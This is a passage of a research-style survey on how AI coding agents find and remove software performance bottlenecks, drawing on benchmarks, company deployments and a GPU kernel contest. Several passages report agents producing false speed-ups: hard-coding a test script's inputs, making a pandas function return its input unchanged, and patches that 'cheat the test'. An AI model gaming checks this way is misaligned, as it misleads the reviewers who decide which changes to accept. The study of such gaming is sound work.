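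Google applies this view on a large scale. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches billions of lines of the company's code for known kinds of waste. A small team first chooses a kind of waste from a collection of past improvements. A common one is a list that grows without space reserved for it, so the computer has to keep moving the list somewhere larger. ECO uses profiles from all of Google's data centres to find functions that use enough computing resources to matter, and picks out those that resemble code engineers have improved before. A language model then writes the fix.

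The fix then goes through automated tests, and the model reviews its own work against a checklist. If the fix passes, the system sends it to the engineers who own the code, and they decide whether to accept it. After release, Google monitors the program's use of resources and can undo the change.

Engineers accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, which altered over 25,000 lines and saved computing power equal to several hundred thousand processor cores. Google had to undo fewer than 0.5% of them. For three kinds of waste, Lin and colleagues also report what happened to every proposal:

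| Kind of waste | Proposals | Stopped by automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Released and kept | Released, then undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary copies of data | 4,959 | 16% | 36% | 47% | 0.16% |
| Repeated look-ups in a table | 1,421 | 37% | 47% | 15% | 0.14% |
| Lists without reserved space | 4,035 | 20% | 23% | 57% | 0.12% |

About 8,300 of these proposals passed the automatic checks, and reviewers rejected roughly 40% of those. The low rate of undone changes therefore reflects the work of both the model and its reviewers. It is weak evidence of what would have happened if Google had released everything that passed.

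Reviewers rejected some changes because they preferred the old style, not because the changes were wrong. One reviewer rejected a correct change that reserved space for two items, even though a check further down in the code showed there would always be two. Another replaced a correct change with their own idea, which greatly increased processor use, and Google had to undo it. Nobody has measured how many of the rejected changes would have helped.

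All these evaluations used Gemini Pro 1.0, a model from 2023, and newer models may produce fewer bad proposals. On three small test programs, an expert achieved speed-ups of 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82×, while the model's typical speed-ups with a simple prompt were 1.01×, 1.05× and 1.22×. Lin and colleagues reply that the model does not have to beat the expert, because most of Google's programs are individually too small to justify an expert's time and the model can work on all of them.

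Meta divides the work similarly. Its agents investigate slowdowns, look for savings and write pull requests for engineers to review. Meta (2026) reports that an investigation that took a person about ten hours can now take about 30 minutes. The efficiency programme that uses these agents has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but the agents' share of that total is unclear. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (2026), a set of notes on Meta's account, the fix for a slowdown goes to the engineer whose change caused it. That engineer is likely to know whether the fix would defeat the purpose of the original change.

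### Arrangements that mix the views

The three views do not exclude each other. Shui and colleagues have an expert build the harness, steer when progress stalls and approve each new version. Users of AlphaEvolve can give direction before the search begins. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns software that calculates with encrypted data, describes a set-up that includes instructions based on expert advice as well as a scoring function.

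JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, combined a long search with human approval. It used AlphaEvolve to speed up its code editor, and two candidates did well on a quick artificial benchmark. *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) reports that only one made a difference users would notice in tests of the complete editor. With the other, the task took 17.5 seconds, about the same as before. The company's engineers remain in charge of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

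Using an expert at every stage takes more human time than following any one of the three views, so a team that combines them still has to decide which stages are worth an expert's time.

### Where the views part

That decision depends on five questions. The first is who finds the bottleneck. AVO's agent received a kernel that everyone already knew was important, and AlphaEvolve's users mark the code it may change, so the success of these systems does not show that a model can find the slow part of a large program. ECO searches a whole company's code, but only for kinds of waste that engineers have chosen.

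The first two views disagree about how much an expert's direction adds. Supporters of the first can point to searches that recovered after a person stepped in. Supporters of the second can answer that more attempts, or a supervising model, might have done the same. Settling this requires comparing searches with and without an expert, using the same model, tools and budget.

If direction helps, experts need to know what form it should take. Shui and colleagues supply reference kernels, documentation and written procedures. Oliaro and colleagues recommend asking a short question that doesn't contain the answer, because they think the agent can find the information itself once it knows where to look.

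People also disagree about whether measurement can replace judgement. AVO accepts any version that passes the tests and is at least as fast as the best so far. JetBrains' weaker candidate would have passed a rule like that on the quick benchmark. But a more realistic measurement exposed its weakness, so the example supports better tests at least as much as it supports human judgement.

It remains unclear whether reviewers can handle the extra work. Lin and colleagues call the extra load from ECO negligible, at less than 0.1% of overall resources. But Google's engineers already review automated changes as part of their paid work. Volunteers who maintain an open-source library may have far less time to review a stream of proposals, two in five of which they would reject.

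## Whether models find the bottleneck without help

To find a bottleneck without an expert's diagnosis, a model has to choose a workload that exposes the problem, locate the code responsible, and keep searching when a first edit brings only a small gain. Failure at any of these steps can produce a correct patch that barely helps, but the remedies differ. A model that picks the wrong workload needs information about how people use the program, while one that stops early may need only another attempt.

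### Choosing a workload

Most tests of performance work supply the workload. Epoch AI's *GSO*, a page about one widely used set of tasks, reproduces the instructions agents receive: a script, a request to make it run faster, and a warning not to tune the code only for that script's inputs.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing step directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads for known performance fixes. The model had the expert's patch and the relevant files, and only had to write a script that ran faster after the patch than before. In 47% of cases, its script showed no significant speed-up. In 76% of cases, the workload written by a person showed a larger gain than the model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model from 2025, and current models may do much better.

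For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a model write test scripts as workloads for each known expert fix. They ran the scripts before and after the fix, and kept the fixes that showed a clear gain on several scripts. This works for building a set of tasks, but a model facing an unfamiliar program has no faster version to compare against.

A project's existing tests are a poor substitute for purpose-built workloads. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran experts' patches from three sets of tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, which uses the projects' own unit tests as workloads, the patches changed running time by a median of 0.03%, and only 11 of 140 met the set's own standard for a real gain in every run. In the other two sets, which have purpose-built workloads, the median patch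 cut running time by more than half. Unit tests are usually quick and spend little time in the code that the expert improved, so a model that times the existing tests could miss the value of a good fix.

### Reading the bottleneck from the code

Yi, Gay and Leitner (2026) tested how well models can find a bottleneck by reading alone in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* They screened more than 3,000 changes in 30 open-source Java projects and kept 65 in which developers had measurably improved speed. These 65 tasks come from Kafka (which passes messages between programs), Netty (network connections), Presto (database queries) and RoaringBitmap (compressed sets of numbers).

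Four models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from DeepSeek) received the full text of the relevant files, never more than three. That alone removes most of the search that a real project would require. The prompt came in four versions:

- the code and a general request to make it faster;
- the same with the developers' timing code, which shows the workload;
- the same with a short description of the problem, taken from the developers' notes;
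- the same with both the timing code and the description.

If a patch did not apply, compile or pass the project's tests, a repair loop sent the error message back to the model, at most two or three times depending on the kind of failure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop raised the share of usable patches from 50% to 67%. But the loop gave the models no timings, and they could not run a profiler.

Without a hint, 59% of the patches that passed the tests addressed a different problem from the one the developers had fixed. The timing code reduced this to 43%, and the description reduced it to 5%. Patches that addressed a different problem had a median speed-up of 1.01×. The median was 1.11× for patches that addressed the same problem with a different method, and 2.27× for those that used the developers' method. Yi and colleagues also list one representative result per task for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of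 its 40 unhinted patches, 21 sped up the program by 5% or less or slowed it down, compared with 10 of 41 when it had both hints.

The 59% figure probably overstates the models' weakness. Prompts without the timing code do not show which inputs the developers cared about. The scoring used the measurement that the developers' patch improved most, so a patch that helped in some other case would count as a miss. This does not explain the 43% figure, because those prompts showed the workload. The description that nearly eliminated the misses was a diagnosis written by people who had already found the bottleneck.

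In one Presto task, the developers made a calculation about 145,000 times faster by letting it skip a slow step, similar to the early exit that ChatGPT-4 missed in Pillow in 2023. Gemini's patch achieved a 1.03× speedup with no hints or with either of two hints alone, and about 118,000× with both. In a Netty task, the developers improved performance by 21% by taking the newest item from a queue instead of the oldest, because its data was more likely to be in the processor's cache. DeepSeek R1 identified thread coordination as the bottleneck instead, and one of its rewrites ran at about a third of the original speed.

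Models sometimes found optimizations that the developers had missed. For one Kafka task, the developers split a lock (a mechanism that makes threads wait for each other) and got a 1.28× speedup. Gemini, given the timing code, found cases in which the program did not need the lock and got an 8.81× speedup.

### Large libraries with the workload supplied

Agents that can run code should have an advantage over models that only read it. In SWE-fficiency, the set of 498 tasks that Ma and colleagues built, an agent receives a complete Python library such as NumPy or pandas and a script that runs slowly. It can explore, edit and time the code for up to three hours. Its patch must pass the library's tests, and the score compares its speed-up with that of the expert whose patch the project adopted:

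speed-up ratio = model's speed-up / expert's speed-up

If the expert made the script 5× faster and the model made it 1.2× faster, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speed-up. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio.

The best score among 15 models, mostly from 2025, was 0.225×, by Claude Opus 4.5. That model beat the expert on 43% of tasks, achieved a smaller gain on 47%, and broke the tests on 9%. Its score does not show how its typical patch compares with the expert's, because the harmonic mean gives most weight to the worst results. Suppose a model equals the expert on nine tasks and gains nothing on a tenth, where the expert achieved a 100× speedup. Its ratios are nine 1s and a 0.01, and its score is 10/(9 + 100), or 0.09. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ten worst of the 498 tasks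 carry 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in a model's score.

The models fell short largely because they edited the wrong part of the code. Ma and colleagues traced the experts' gains to individual functions and found that more than 68% came from functions the models never edited. The models were often close to the right place, since they edited the same files as the experts more than half the time.

A model can miss the bottleneck by changing a function too deep in the call stack, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on a pandas task. The expert changed a function nearer the start of the chain of calls, in another file, and gained much more. A change at that level can make a whole branch of calls faster or unnecessary. Ma and colleagues drew the task's profile as a flame graph, in which each bar is a function, the bar's width is its share of the running time, and the functions it calls sit on the next level.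 A function that only calls slow code also appears as a wide bar, so even a good profile doesn't show which function in the chain to change.

Some agents exploited peculiarities of the supplied script instead of finding the bottleneck. They hard-coded the expected array shapes or data types into the library, which made that one script fast but would help few other users. One agent made a pandas function return its input table unchanged. These false speed-ups are mainly a problem for whoever decides which changes to accept, but they also inflate any count of the bottlenecks models have found.

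GSO guards against this with hidden tests on other inputs. Its 102 tasks come from ten codebases, and the expert changed code in C, Rust or another language beneath the Python layer in about 60% of them. An agent succeeds if its patch is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. In May 2025 the best model, Claude 4, succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GPT-4o on none. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others. When asked to speed up one NumPy function, it read the C files that contained the slow code but overrode the function in Python instead of changing them.

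In 2025, models often couldn't write the code to remove a bottleneck even when they were told where it was. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini plans that described the expert's method and named the files to change, and its success rate in one attempt still reached only 5.7%.

### Results in 2026, and what a profile adds

Those scores are now out of date. Chen and colleagues compared ten publicly released sets of patches for GSO and SWE-fficiency, using data collected up to the end of April 2026. On 384 of 450 tasks (85%), at least one patch matched or beat the expert's, and on 449 at least one made the program faster. Patches that fall short now usually speed up the program, but not by enough.

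This result overstates how well any single model does, because it takes the best of ten patches for each task, chosen with hindsight. It is also weak evidence about GSO's harder tasks, because only 39 of them passed the re-run checks. The other 411 of the 450 tasks come from SWE-fficiency, where most of the experts' changes are in Python or Cython, a compiled relative of Python.

Deng and colleagues report results for one model, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. In OpenHands, a standard framework for coding agents, it matched the expert on 19.6% of GSO tasks and 26% of a 100-task sample from SWE-fficiency. These scores are hack-adjusted, meaning they exclude patches that cheat the test. The GSO leaderboard now publishes hack-adjusted scores beside the raw ones.

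Their system, PerfAgent, measures how much better the same model does when software carries out part of the investigation. The software profiles the workload, including compiled code beneath the Python layer, and drops samples from data loading. A separate language model call then briefly summarizes the slowest functions in the remaining samples. After each submitted patch, the system rebuilds the library, runs the tests the patch affects, profiles again and prompts the model for further improvement, up to five times. It keeps the fastest correct version.

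| What GPT-5.1 received | GSO | SWE-fficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, without the loop | 19.6% | 26% |
| Repeated attempts with timings | 29.4% | 46% |
| Repeated attempts with timings and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| Repeated attempts with timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| All of these (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 74% |

On GSO, the repeated attempts alone added almost ten percentage points, and profiles then added five. Part of the first increase may come from the framework, which is different in the last four rows. The test results lowered the agent's GSO score when it had no profile and raised the score when it had one. Deng and colleagues think the profile encourages ambitious changes and the tests keep those changes correct.

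The profile matters most when the slow code lies beneath the Python layer. On the GSO tasks where the expert changed such code, success rose from 18.3% with the loop alone to 25.0% with profiles and 31.7% with the complete system. In the NumPy task whose bottleneck Python's profiler could not detect, the agent first tried two shortcuts, which gave speedups of 1.40× and 2.36×. Fresh profiles still showed the bottleneck in the C layer. On its third attempt the agent wrote a new C routine that reached 5.56×, then refined it to reach 5.87×. The OpenHands agent stopped at its first shortcut.

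The agent did much less well when it was told how to profile but left to decide when. With those instructions, GPT-5.1 scored 16.7% on GSO, slightly below the OpenHands result, and 44% on the SWE-fficiency sample. It was better at using a diagnosis than at producing one. Kimi-K2, a weaker model, had trouble even using a diagnosis, and the full system raised its GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%.

### Going on after the first gain

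Agents stopped early in every one of these sets of tasks where they could choose when to finish. In SWE-fficiency, agents could take 100 actions, but those that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, meaning that the agents accept the first measurable improvement. In one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for data without missing values and stopped at a 2.3× speedup. The expert changed the same function to avoid a slow conversion altogether and reached 20.5×.

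Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers allows a direct comparison between models and people. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), by Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, describes how successive models overtook the applicants. More than 1,000 people had taken the test, which asks them to speed up a program on a simulated AI processor. They could use AI tools and had four hours, later reduced to two. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants.

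Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped, treating the processor's memory speed as a hard limit. According to Hume, most people reach the same conclusion, but the structure of the problem allows a way around the limit. When he told the model what score was possible, without saying how to reach it, the model found this workaround. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best human result in that time. The applicant who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the comparison is partly between two ways of using Claude.

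The score counts the processor's clock cycles, so lower is better. Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 in that session, 1,487 after 11.5 hours in a system that gave it more computing time, and later 1,363 in an improved version of it. In January 2026, the fastest human solution, made without a time limit, was still substantially better. Opus 4.5 also failed a puzzle that Hume wrote for a tiny, unusual set of instructions. He thinks people keep an advantage on problems unlike anything in a model's training.

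Newer models also stopped while the code could still be made faster. In July 2026, Cui and colleagues let agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finish a task and write a handover note, then started a fresh session from the improved code. The second session made the code faster in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%. The trials covered only two tasks, and small differences may be noise. But in four of the trials, the same model and framework continued its own work and still gained 15% to 79%, so the first session had stopped before making improvements it was capable of.

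### GPU kernels in November 2026

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study of how agents investigate performance. It asked 28 models to turn 30 small scientific programs from ordinary C into fast GPU code on NVIDIA's B300 processor. The agents had no hints, internet access or budget limit, and in the main runs they had no profiler. They decided when to stop.

The researchers judged speed against a roofline bound, an estimate of the best performance that the hardware allows for a given method:

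P = min(T, B × I)

T is the processor's peak rate of arithmetic, B is the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte moved. Each second, the B300 can do 75 trillion ordinary operations and move 7.7 trillion bytes. A program that does fewer than about 9.7 operations per byte is therefore limited by memory, and one that does more is limited by arithmetic. Calculating the bound thus identifies the bottleneck without running the program.

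Fable 5.0 and GPT-6 Astra drafted these diagnoses and reviewed each other's bounds until they agreed, and then the researchers checked all 30. For 24 programs, the researchers changed only three bounds, by at most 5.5%. The other six programs repeat a calculation over many time steps, and the models had named the wrong bottleneck for five of them. These five are stencils, which repeatedly update every point of a grid from its neighbours.

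One stencil, jacobi-2d, passes over its grid 1,658 times. The grid is too large to stay on the chip, so a straightforward program must fetch it again for every pass. Each pass does 5 operations and moves 8 bytes per point, or about 0.6 operations per byte, so memory is the limit. The models assumed that the data would move only once in the whole run, which gives about 690 operations per byte and makes arithmetic look like the limit.

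Many models dealt with the memory limit anyway when they wrote code. Sixteen of the 28 beat the bound on at least one stencil by keeping part of the grid on the chip for several passes, a technique called temporal blocking. Models can exceed the bound because it assumes the original method and standard arithmetic units. Over all the programs that passed, the geometric mean was 2.0 times the bound for Gemini 4 Neon, 1.6 times for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.32 times for Kimi K3, the best open-weight model.

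Some models went further and removed the repeated passes. On jacobi-1d, Gemini 4 Neon replaced hundreds of passes with one combined calculation, and its code ran 201 times faster than the bound. But the task checks only the final state of the grid, and a real simulation may need many of the intermediate states.

The models with the strongest results, Gemini 4 Neon and the four large Claude models, estimated performance with numbers in at least 29 of their 30 sessions, and usually formed a hypothesis, tried it and measured the result. The OpenAI models never made such estimates. They spent 6 to 23 minutes on each program and reached 7% to 41% of the bound, while the large Claude models spent 2.1 to 5.7 hours and reached 100% to 156%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this method may not be what makes the programs faster, since stronger models may both work this way and write faster programs.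 Time alone does not explain the results either, because Neon averaged about 76 minutes.

Models are still poor at deciding when to stop. A language model reviewed the records of all 840 sessions and judged only 6 decisions to stop to be justified, 5 of them made by Opus 5.5. Neon and the OpenAI models mostly stopped without giving a reason. The large Claude models more often made the opposite mistake and kept working after the gains had ended. Some early stops clearly missed available gains. In a second round, GPT-6.1 Sol made 18 of 29 programs faster without using the newly available profiler.

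Profilers helped much less here than in PerfAgent. In the 63 cases where an agent ran a profiler and its programs with and without one both worked, 23 programs were more than 10% faster with the profiler and 22 were more than 10% slower. Opus 5.5 used a profiler every time, with 9 programs faster and 9 slower. The difference from PerfAgent may be due to code size. The main difficulty in a large library is finding the slow function, which a profile shows, but in a program of a few loops the agent already knows which code is slow and has to work out why. PerfAgent also chose when to profile and condensed the output, which these agents had to do for themselves.

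### What current models find and what they miss

On a small program with a fixed workload, the leading models of late 2026 find many bottlenecks unaided, including repeated memory traffic, unused hardware units and sometimes a slow algorithm. On heat-3d, a three-dimensional stencil, Fable 5.2's version ran 2.5 times as fast as EBISU, which specialists had tuned by hand. Fable 5.2's version reached 73% of the speed of one that Zhang and colleagues had built with Fable 5.0 and human guidance, so the newer model had not found every improvement. In large Python libraries, results up to April 2026 suggest that at least one model can usually remove a bottleneck in the Python code once it has a workload.

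Models have more trouble when the cause is not visible in the code they are reading. The time may go into compiled routines under a Python function, or into calls that a function higher up could have avoided. Cache behaviour and waiting between threads show up only when the program runs. Models also accept some limits as final, as Opus 4.5 did in the hiring test, when rearranging the problem would avoid them. Most of this evidence comes from models released before mid-2026. The Omokage tests cover newer models only on isolated programs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a stencil inside a real application may still be difficult.

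Models' ability to choose a workload is the least tested. In every task except the unhinted Java ones, people had decided in advance which inputs mattered. In ordinary work, that decision often depends on facts that profilers don't record, such as which customers are waiting, which jobs run every night and which delays nobody notices.

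## How much faster the code becomes when an expert gives direction

For most of 2026, the main evidence on how much expert direction helps came from a public contest in which some teams let their agents work alone and others worked with them. A controlled comparison followed in October.

### The FlashInfer contest

FlashInfer is a library of GPU kernels for running language models. In January 2026 its developers opened a contest for AI-written kernels, linked to MLSys, a conference on systems for machine learning. Teams had 13 weeks to speed up five kernels on NVIDIA's B200 processor, according to *FastKernels*. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that the contest received 245 submissions.

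The five kernels come from recent language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens:

- The MoE kernel runs a mixture-of-experts layer. The "experts" in this name are small networks inside the model, and the layer sends each token to eight of them.
- The indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter most for the current one.
- The sparse attention kernel does the attention calculation on those tokens only.
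- The prefill kernel belongs to Gated DeltaNet, a relative of attention that keeps a running summary of the text. It reads a whole prompt and builds the summary.
- The decode kernel updates that summary as the model writes each new token.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe the contest's two tracks in *Technical Report*, an account of their own entry. In the Full-Agent track, teams submitted an agent that had to produce the kernel from start to finish. In the Agent-Assisted track, people and agents could work together, and teams submitted the finished kernel. People still built the agents in the Full-Agent track and wrote their instructions, so "alone" means only that nobody stepped in while the agent worked.

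The organisers scored entries with *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a framework that connects the writing of kernels with their testing and use. A kernel that gave a wrong answer on any workload scored zero. Otherwise its score was the average speed-up over all n workloads:

score = (b₁/t₁ + b₂/t₂ + … + bₙ/tₙ) / n

Here b is the baseline kernel's time on a workload and t is the submitted kernel's time. This average can differ a great deal from the saving in total time. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds on one workload and 1 on another, and a new kernel takes 10 and 0.1, the score is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, although the total time has only fallen from 11 milliseconds to 10.1. Shui and colleagues say the contest's baseline was FlashInfer's own kernel, but Shin and colleagues say it was a simple reference version, so comparing scores from different teams' papers requires some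 care.

### Five kernels with and without people

Shui and colleagues, the Baidu engineers whose arrangement has people steer the search when it reaches a plateau, entered kernels for all five tasks. They also produced a second set without human steering and timed both on the same workloads. For the autonomous set they used LoongFlow, an evolutionary search program that, like AlphaEvolve, generates versions, tests them and builds on the best. Times are averages in microseconds (millionths of a second):

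| Kernel | FlashInfer's own | Search alone | People and agents | Search alone was slower by | Best search result came in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | 463.9 | 1,742.6 | 286.3 | 6.09× | 40 of 40 |
| Indexer | 124.4 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 4.74× | 16 of 20 |
| Sparse attention | 331.7 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 2.04× | 29 of 29 |
| Prefill | 712.2 | 688.9 | 52.0 | 13.25× | 9 of 10 |
| Decode | 6.94 | 8.37 | 6.20 | 1.35× | 10 of 10 |

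The geometric mean of the five gaps is about 4×. On the MoE and decode kernels, the autonomous search did worse than the library it was meant to improve on.

The engineers behind this lead left the coding to agents, which wrote candidates in three programming languages, adapted existing kernels, read the profiles and suggested the next experiment. Besides building the harness and collecting good kernels, the engineers set the goal (the lowest average time over all workloads) and had the agents search the web to fill gaps in the collection. They also planned how the final code should select between several versions of a kernel based on input size.

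The gap was widest for the prefill kernel, where each update to the running summary depends on the one before. A straightforward program therefore handles tokens one at a time and leaves most of the processor idle. A better program groups the tokens into chunks and computes each chunk's effect on the summary algebraically. Most of the work then becomes multiplication of larger matrices, for which GPUs have special hardware. When the assisted team made a chunked kernel the default, the average time fell from 185 microseconds to 52. The autonomous search ended at 689 microseconds, barely faster than the library.

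The fast indexer behind one of the five results later turned out to return wrong selections on rare inputs, and the authors say an older version is safer to release. The 4.74× gap therefore overstates what people and agents had achieved with reliable code.

### How much of the gap comes from the people

The authors conclude that expert direction, good reference code and knowledge of the workloads "remain critical". The gaps are weaker evidence for this than their size suggests, because the two sets of kernels differ in more than whether people were involved. LoongFlow ran for only 10 to 40 rounds per kernel, and on three of the five kernels its best result came in the last round, which suggests the search was still improving when it ended. The paper gives no comparable count for the assisted kernels, though one of them had reached a version labelled v50. Too few rounds can't fully explain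 the gaps, since prefill had the widest gap and decode the narrowest, though both ran for ten rounds.

The choice of an evolutionary search matters more. *FastKernels* cites the designers of AKO, a system that one prize-winning team adapted for the contest, who say that search-based methods did far worse there than simply letting a coding agent work on the kernel. So the evolutionary search may have been a weak baseline, and a coding agent left alone for as long as the assisted team worked might have closed part of the gap. But AKO's designers built a competing system, and they give no figures comparable with those of Shui and colleagues.

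Results with other autonomous systems support the suspicion. *FastKernels* compared Claude Code with KDA, which won the Full-Agent track for the MoE kernel. KDA runs the same Claude model, but makes it plan first and has a GPT model review the work. Without human direction, KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code 0.35 on a measure that combines speed, correctness and the range of AI models in which the kernels work. Most of the difference came from reliability. KDA's usable kernels ran correctly in all 11 AI models and Claude Code's in 6, while the speed-ups were almost equal, at 1.13× and 1.09×. If the choice of software alone can triple a score, comparing one autonomous system with one assisted team can't show how much the people added.

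Human involvement did not guarantee a fast kernel either. Shin and colleagues entered the Agent-Assisted track for prefill and decode as team MSINFER. Their kernels passed every test and reached an official speed-up of 1.58×, but finished outside the top three. Their prefill kernel took about 239 microseconds, while the third-place entry in the same track took 52, according to Shui and colleagues.

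The MSINFER team improved the arithmetic, the movement of data and the division of work, but its program always handled one token at a time. After large early gains, further changes of this kind brought little. The leading entries processed tokens in chunks, but the team never made that change. At least on the decode kernel, it changed one thing at a time and immediately undid whatever made the code slower. This rule protects against mistakes, but it also blocks any redesign that runs slowly until it is complete. Oliaro and colleagues describe the same problem for agents working alone.

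The team also got misleading measurements. On rented machines, its decode kernel seemed to be 1.98× as fast as FlashInfer's, but in an official run the kernel reached only 0.80× of FlashInfer's speed. People who rely on such measurements can confidently direct agents the wrong way.

Results from a University of Washington team complicate the comparison. The team won the Full-Agent track for the prefill and decode kernels and came second in the Agent-Assisted track for the same kernels. Kamahori and colleagues report that nobody on the team wrote or edited kernel code in any of its entries. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote all of it, including a chunked prefill kernel. Coding agents could therefore write the structural version by the spring of 2026, but the contest doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without a hint.

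### Direction from people who never read the code

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a sharper division of work at the Chinese company Intellifusion. People neither wrote nor reviewed kernel code. They set up the workflow, defined the rules on correctness and cheating, supplied some key references and redirected the search when it stalled.

The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, had separate jobs:

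1. A planner read the best kernel so far, its profile and the history of earlier attempts, and proposed directions.
2. Several coders tried these directions in parallel, each with its own GPU.
3. A synthesizer merged the most effective changes into one kernel.
4. A profiler measured the result and identified the bottleneck.
5. A researcher searched the web when the coders had failed several times in the same direction.

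The team worked on three of the five contest kernels and used about 1.9 billion tokens, more than half of them on the MoE kernel. In the official evaluation, that kernel ran 1.71× as fast as FlashInfer's. The best entry in the Agent-Assisted track for the same kernel reached 1.68×. The difference is less than 2%, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie shows that nobody had to read the code to reach the top of this task. Checking still mattered, because some early runs produced false speed-ups of more than 1,000×.

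The other two kernels compare less well with Baidu's. For sparse attention with eight tokens, Luo and colleagues report about 26 microseconds on a typical workload, and Shui and colleagues report about 15. The two teams used different machines and perhaps different settings, but a gap this wide probably reflects the code. Luo and colleagues think their attention kernel needs a substantial redesign before it can go much faster.

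The people in this arrangement were still busy. Luo and colleagues list three failures that they had to correct repeatedly:

- The agents went on making small adjustments after progress had stopped, and often proposed nothing bolder until someone pushed them.
- After a failed test, they sometimes threw out a change that had helped, when an unrelated bug had caused the failure.
- They looked too little at outside code and missed examples that they needed for a stronger kernel.

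The workflow already had a planner to change direction and a researcher to find references, so the team had tried to automate fixes for at least two of these failures, but people still had to step in. Abandoning a good change is perhaps the most serious of the three, because an agent that has recorded an idea as harmful is unlikely to return to it unless someone notices that the evidence against it was bad.

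Luo and colleagues say that redirecting the agents does not always require deep knowledge of GPU programming. They describe it as closer to management, and say that limited knowledge of the field can be enough to recognise a promising direction. If so, many more people could do it than could write the kernels. But the team did not repeat its runs without the interventions, or with people of different skill, so we can't tell how much of the 1.71× speedup came from the agents and how much from the people who redirected them.

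### The same models with and without an expert's design

In October 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, published *D2K-Bench*, which makes the comparison that the contest lacked. They chose 26 kernel tasks from software for training and running language models. An expert had already written a fast kernel for each. The researchers turned the ideas behind each kernel into a written design, then ran each of five models twice on every task, once with the design and once without it. Both runs had the same task description, tools, hardware and limit of 350 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model together with the commands it runs. Neither run included the expert's code, and the design left out settings such as block sizes, which the model had to find for itself.

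Each design has three levels, which are easiest to follow in a task taken from Muon, a method for training AI models. The task starts with a wide matrix X, in one workload 4,096 rows by 11,008 columns, and updates it five times. Each update first multiplies X by its own transpose (X with rows and columns exchanged) to get a smaller square matrix R, and then uses R to change X:

R = X Xᵀ

P = aI + bR + cR²

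new X = P X

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, and a, b and c are fixed numbers that differ from step to step. A direct program multiplies with the large matrix twice in each step, ten times in all.

**Level 1 is the idea behind the algorithm.** Each step only multiplies X from the left by a square matrix, so the program can first compute the product Q = P₄P₃P₂P₁P₀ and then apply Q to X once. It can also update R without using X, because the next R equals P R Pᵀ. In exact arithmetic, the answer is the same.

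**Level 2 specifies where each value is stored and how long it is kept.** X stays unchanged while the program updates only the square matrices R and Q. Rounding errors build up over several steps, so the program restarts after the second step by applying Q to X, rebuilding R from the result, and discarding the old R and Q before it continues. With the restart, the program multiplies with the large matrix four times instead of ten, but it does more work on the small ones.

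**Level 3 concerns the processor.** R is symmetric, so the half above its diagonal mirrors the half below. The kernel can calculate one half and write each block of results to both places, which saves nearly half the arithmetic in those products.

With all three levels, the share of correct kernels rose from 93.1% to 98.5%, or from 121 to 128 of the 130 pairs of model and task. The whole of that increase came from two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The other three models were correct on every task either way, so for them the designs could only affect speed. The table gives their geometric mean speed-ups over a common starting point, the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task without a design:

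| Author of the kernels | Without the design | With the design | Gain from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68× | 3.33× | 1.24× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38× | 2.31× | 1.67× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31× | 2.01× | 1.53× |
| The three models together | 1.69× | 2.49× | 1.47× |
| Human experts | 2.33× | | |

A written design made the leading models' kernels about 1.5 times as fast. This gain is much smaller than the 4× average gap in the contest, as one would expect when both sides use the same coding agent with the same budget. The tasks and the form of help also differ, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how weak the evolutionary search was.

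Without any design, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were already about 15% faster on average than the experts'. With the designs, which describe the experts' slower kernels, its kernels were 43% faster. A model can evidently write faster code than an expert and still lack some of the expert's ideas.

Astra also gained the least of the three, which could mean that direction will help less as models improve, but the weakest models do not fit that pattern. GLM-5.3's overall score rose by only 14% and Kimi K3's by 19%, and much of this came from fewer failures. A failed task scores 0.5×, so GLM-5.3's four fewer failures would have raised its score by about 11% even if the newly correct kernels had only matched the starting point. With the designs, GLM-5.3 beat the starting point on 16 tasks, one fewer than without them. PerfAgent's profiles likewise did little for Kimi-K2. These results suggest that direction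 helps most when a model can carry out a difficult design but would not have found it on its own.

### Which level of the design helped

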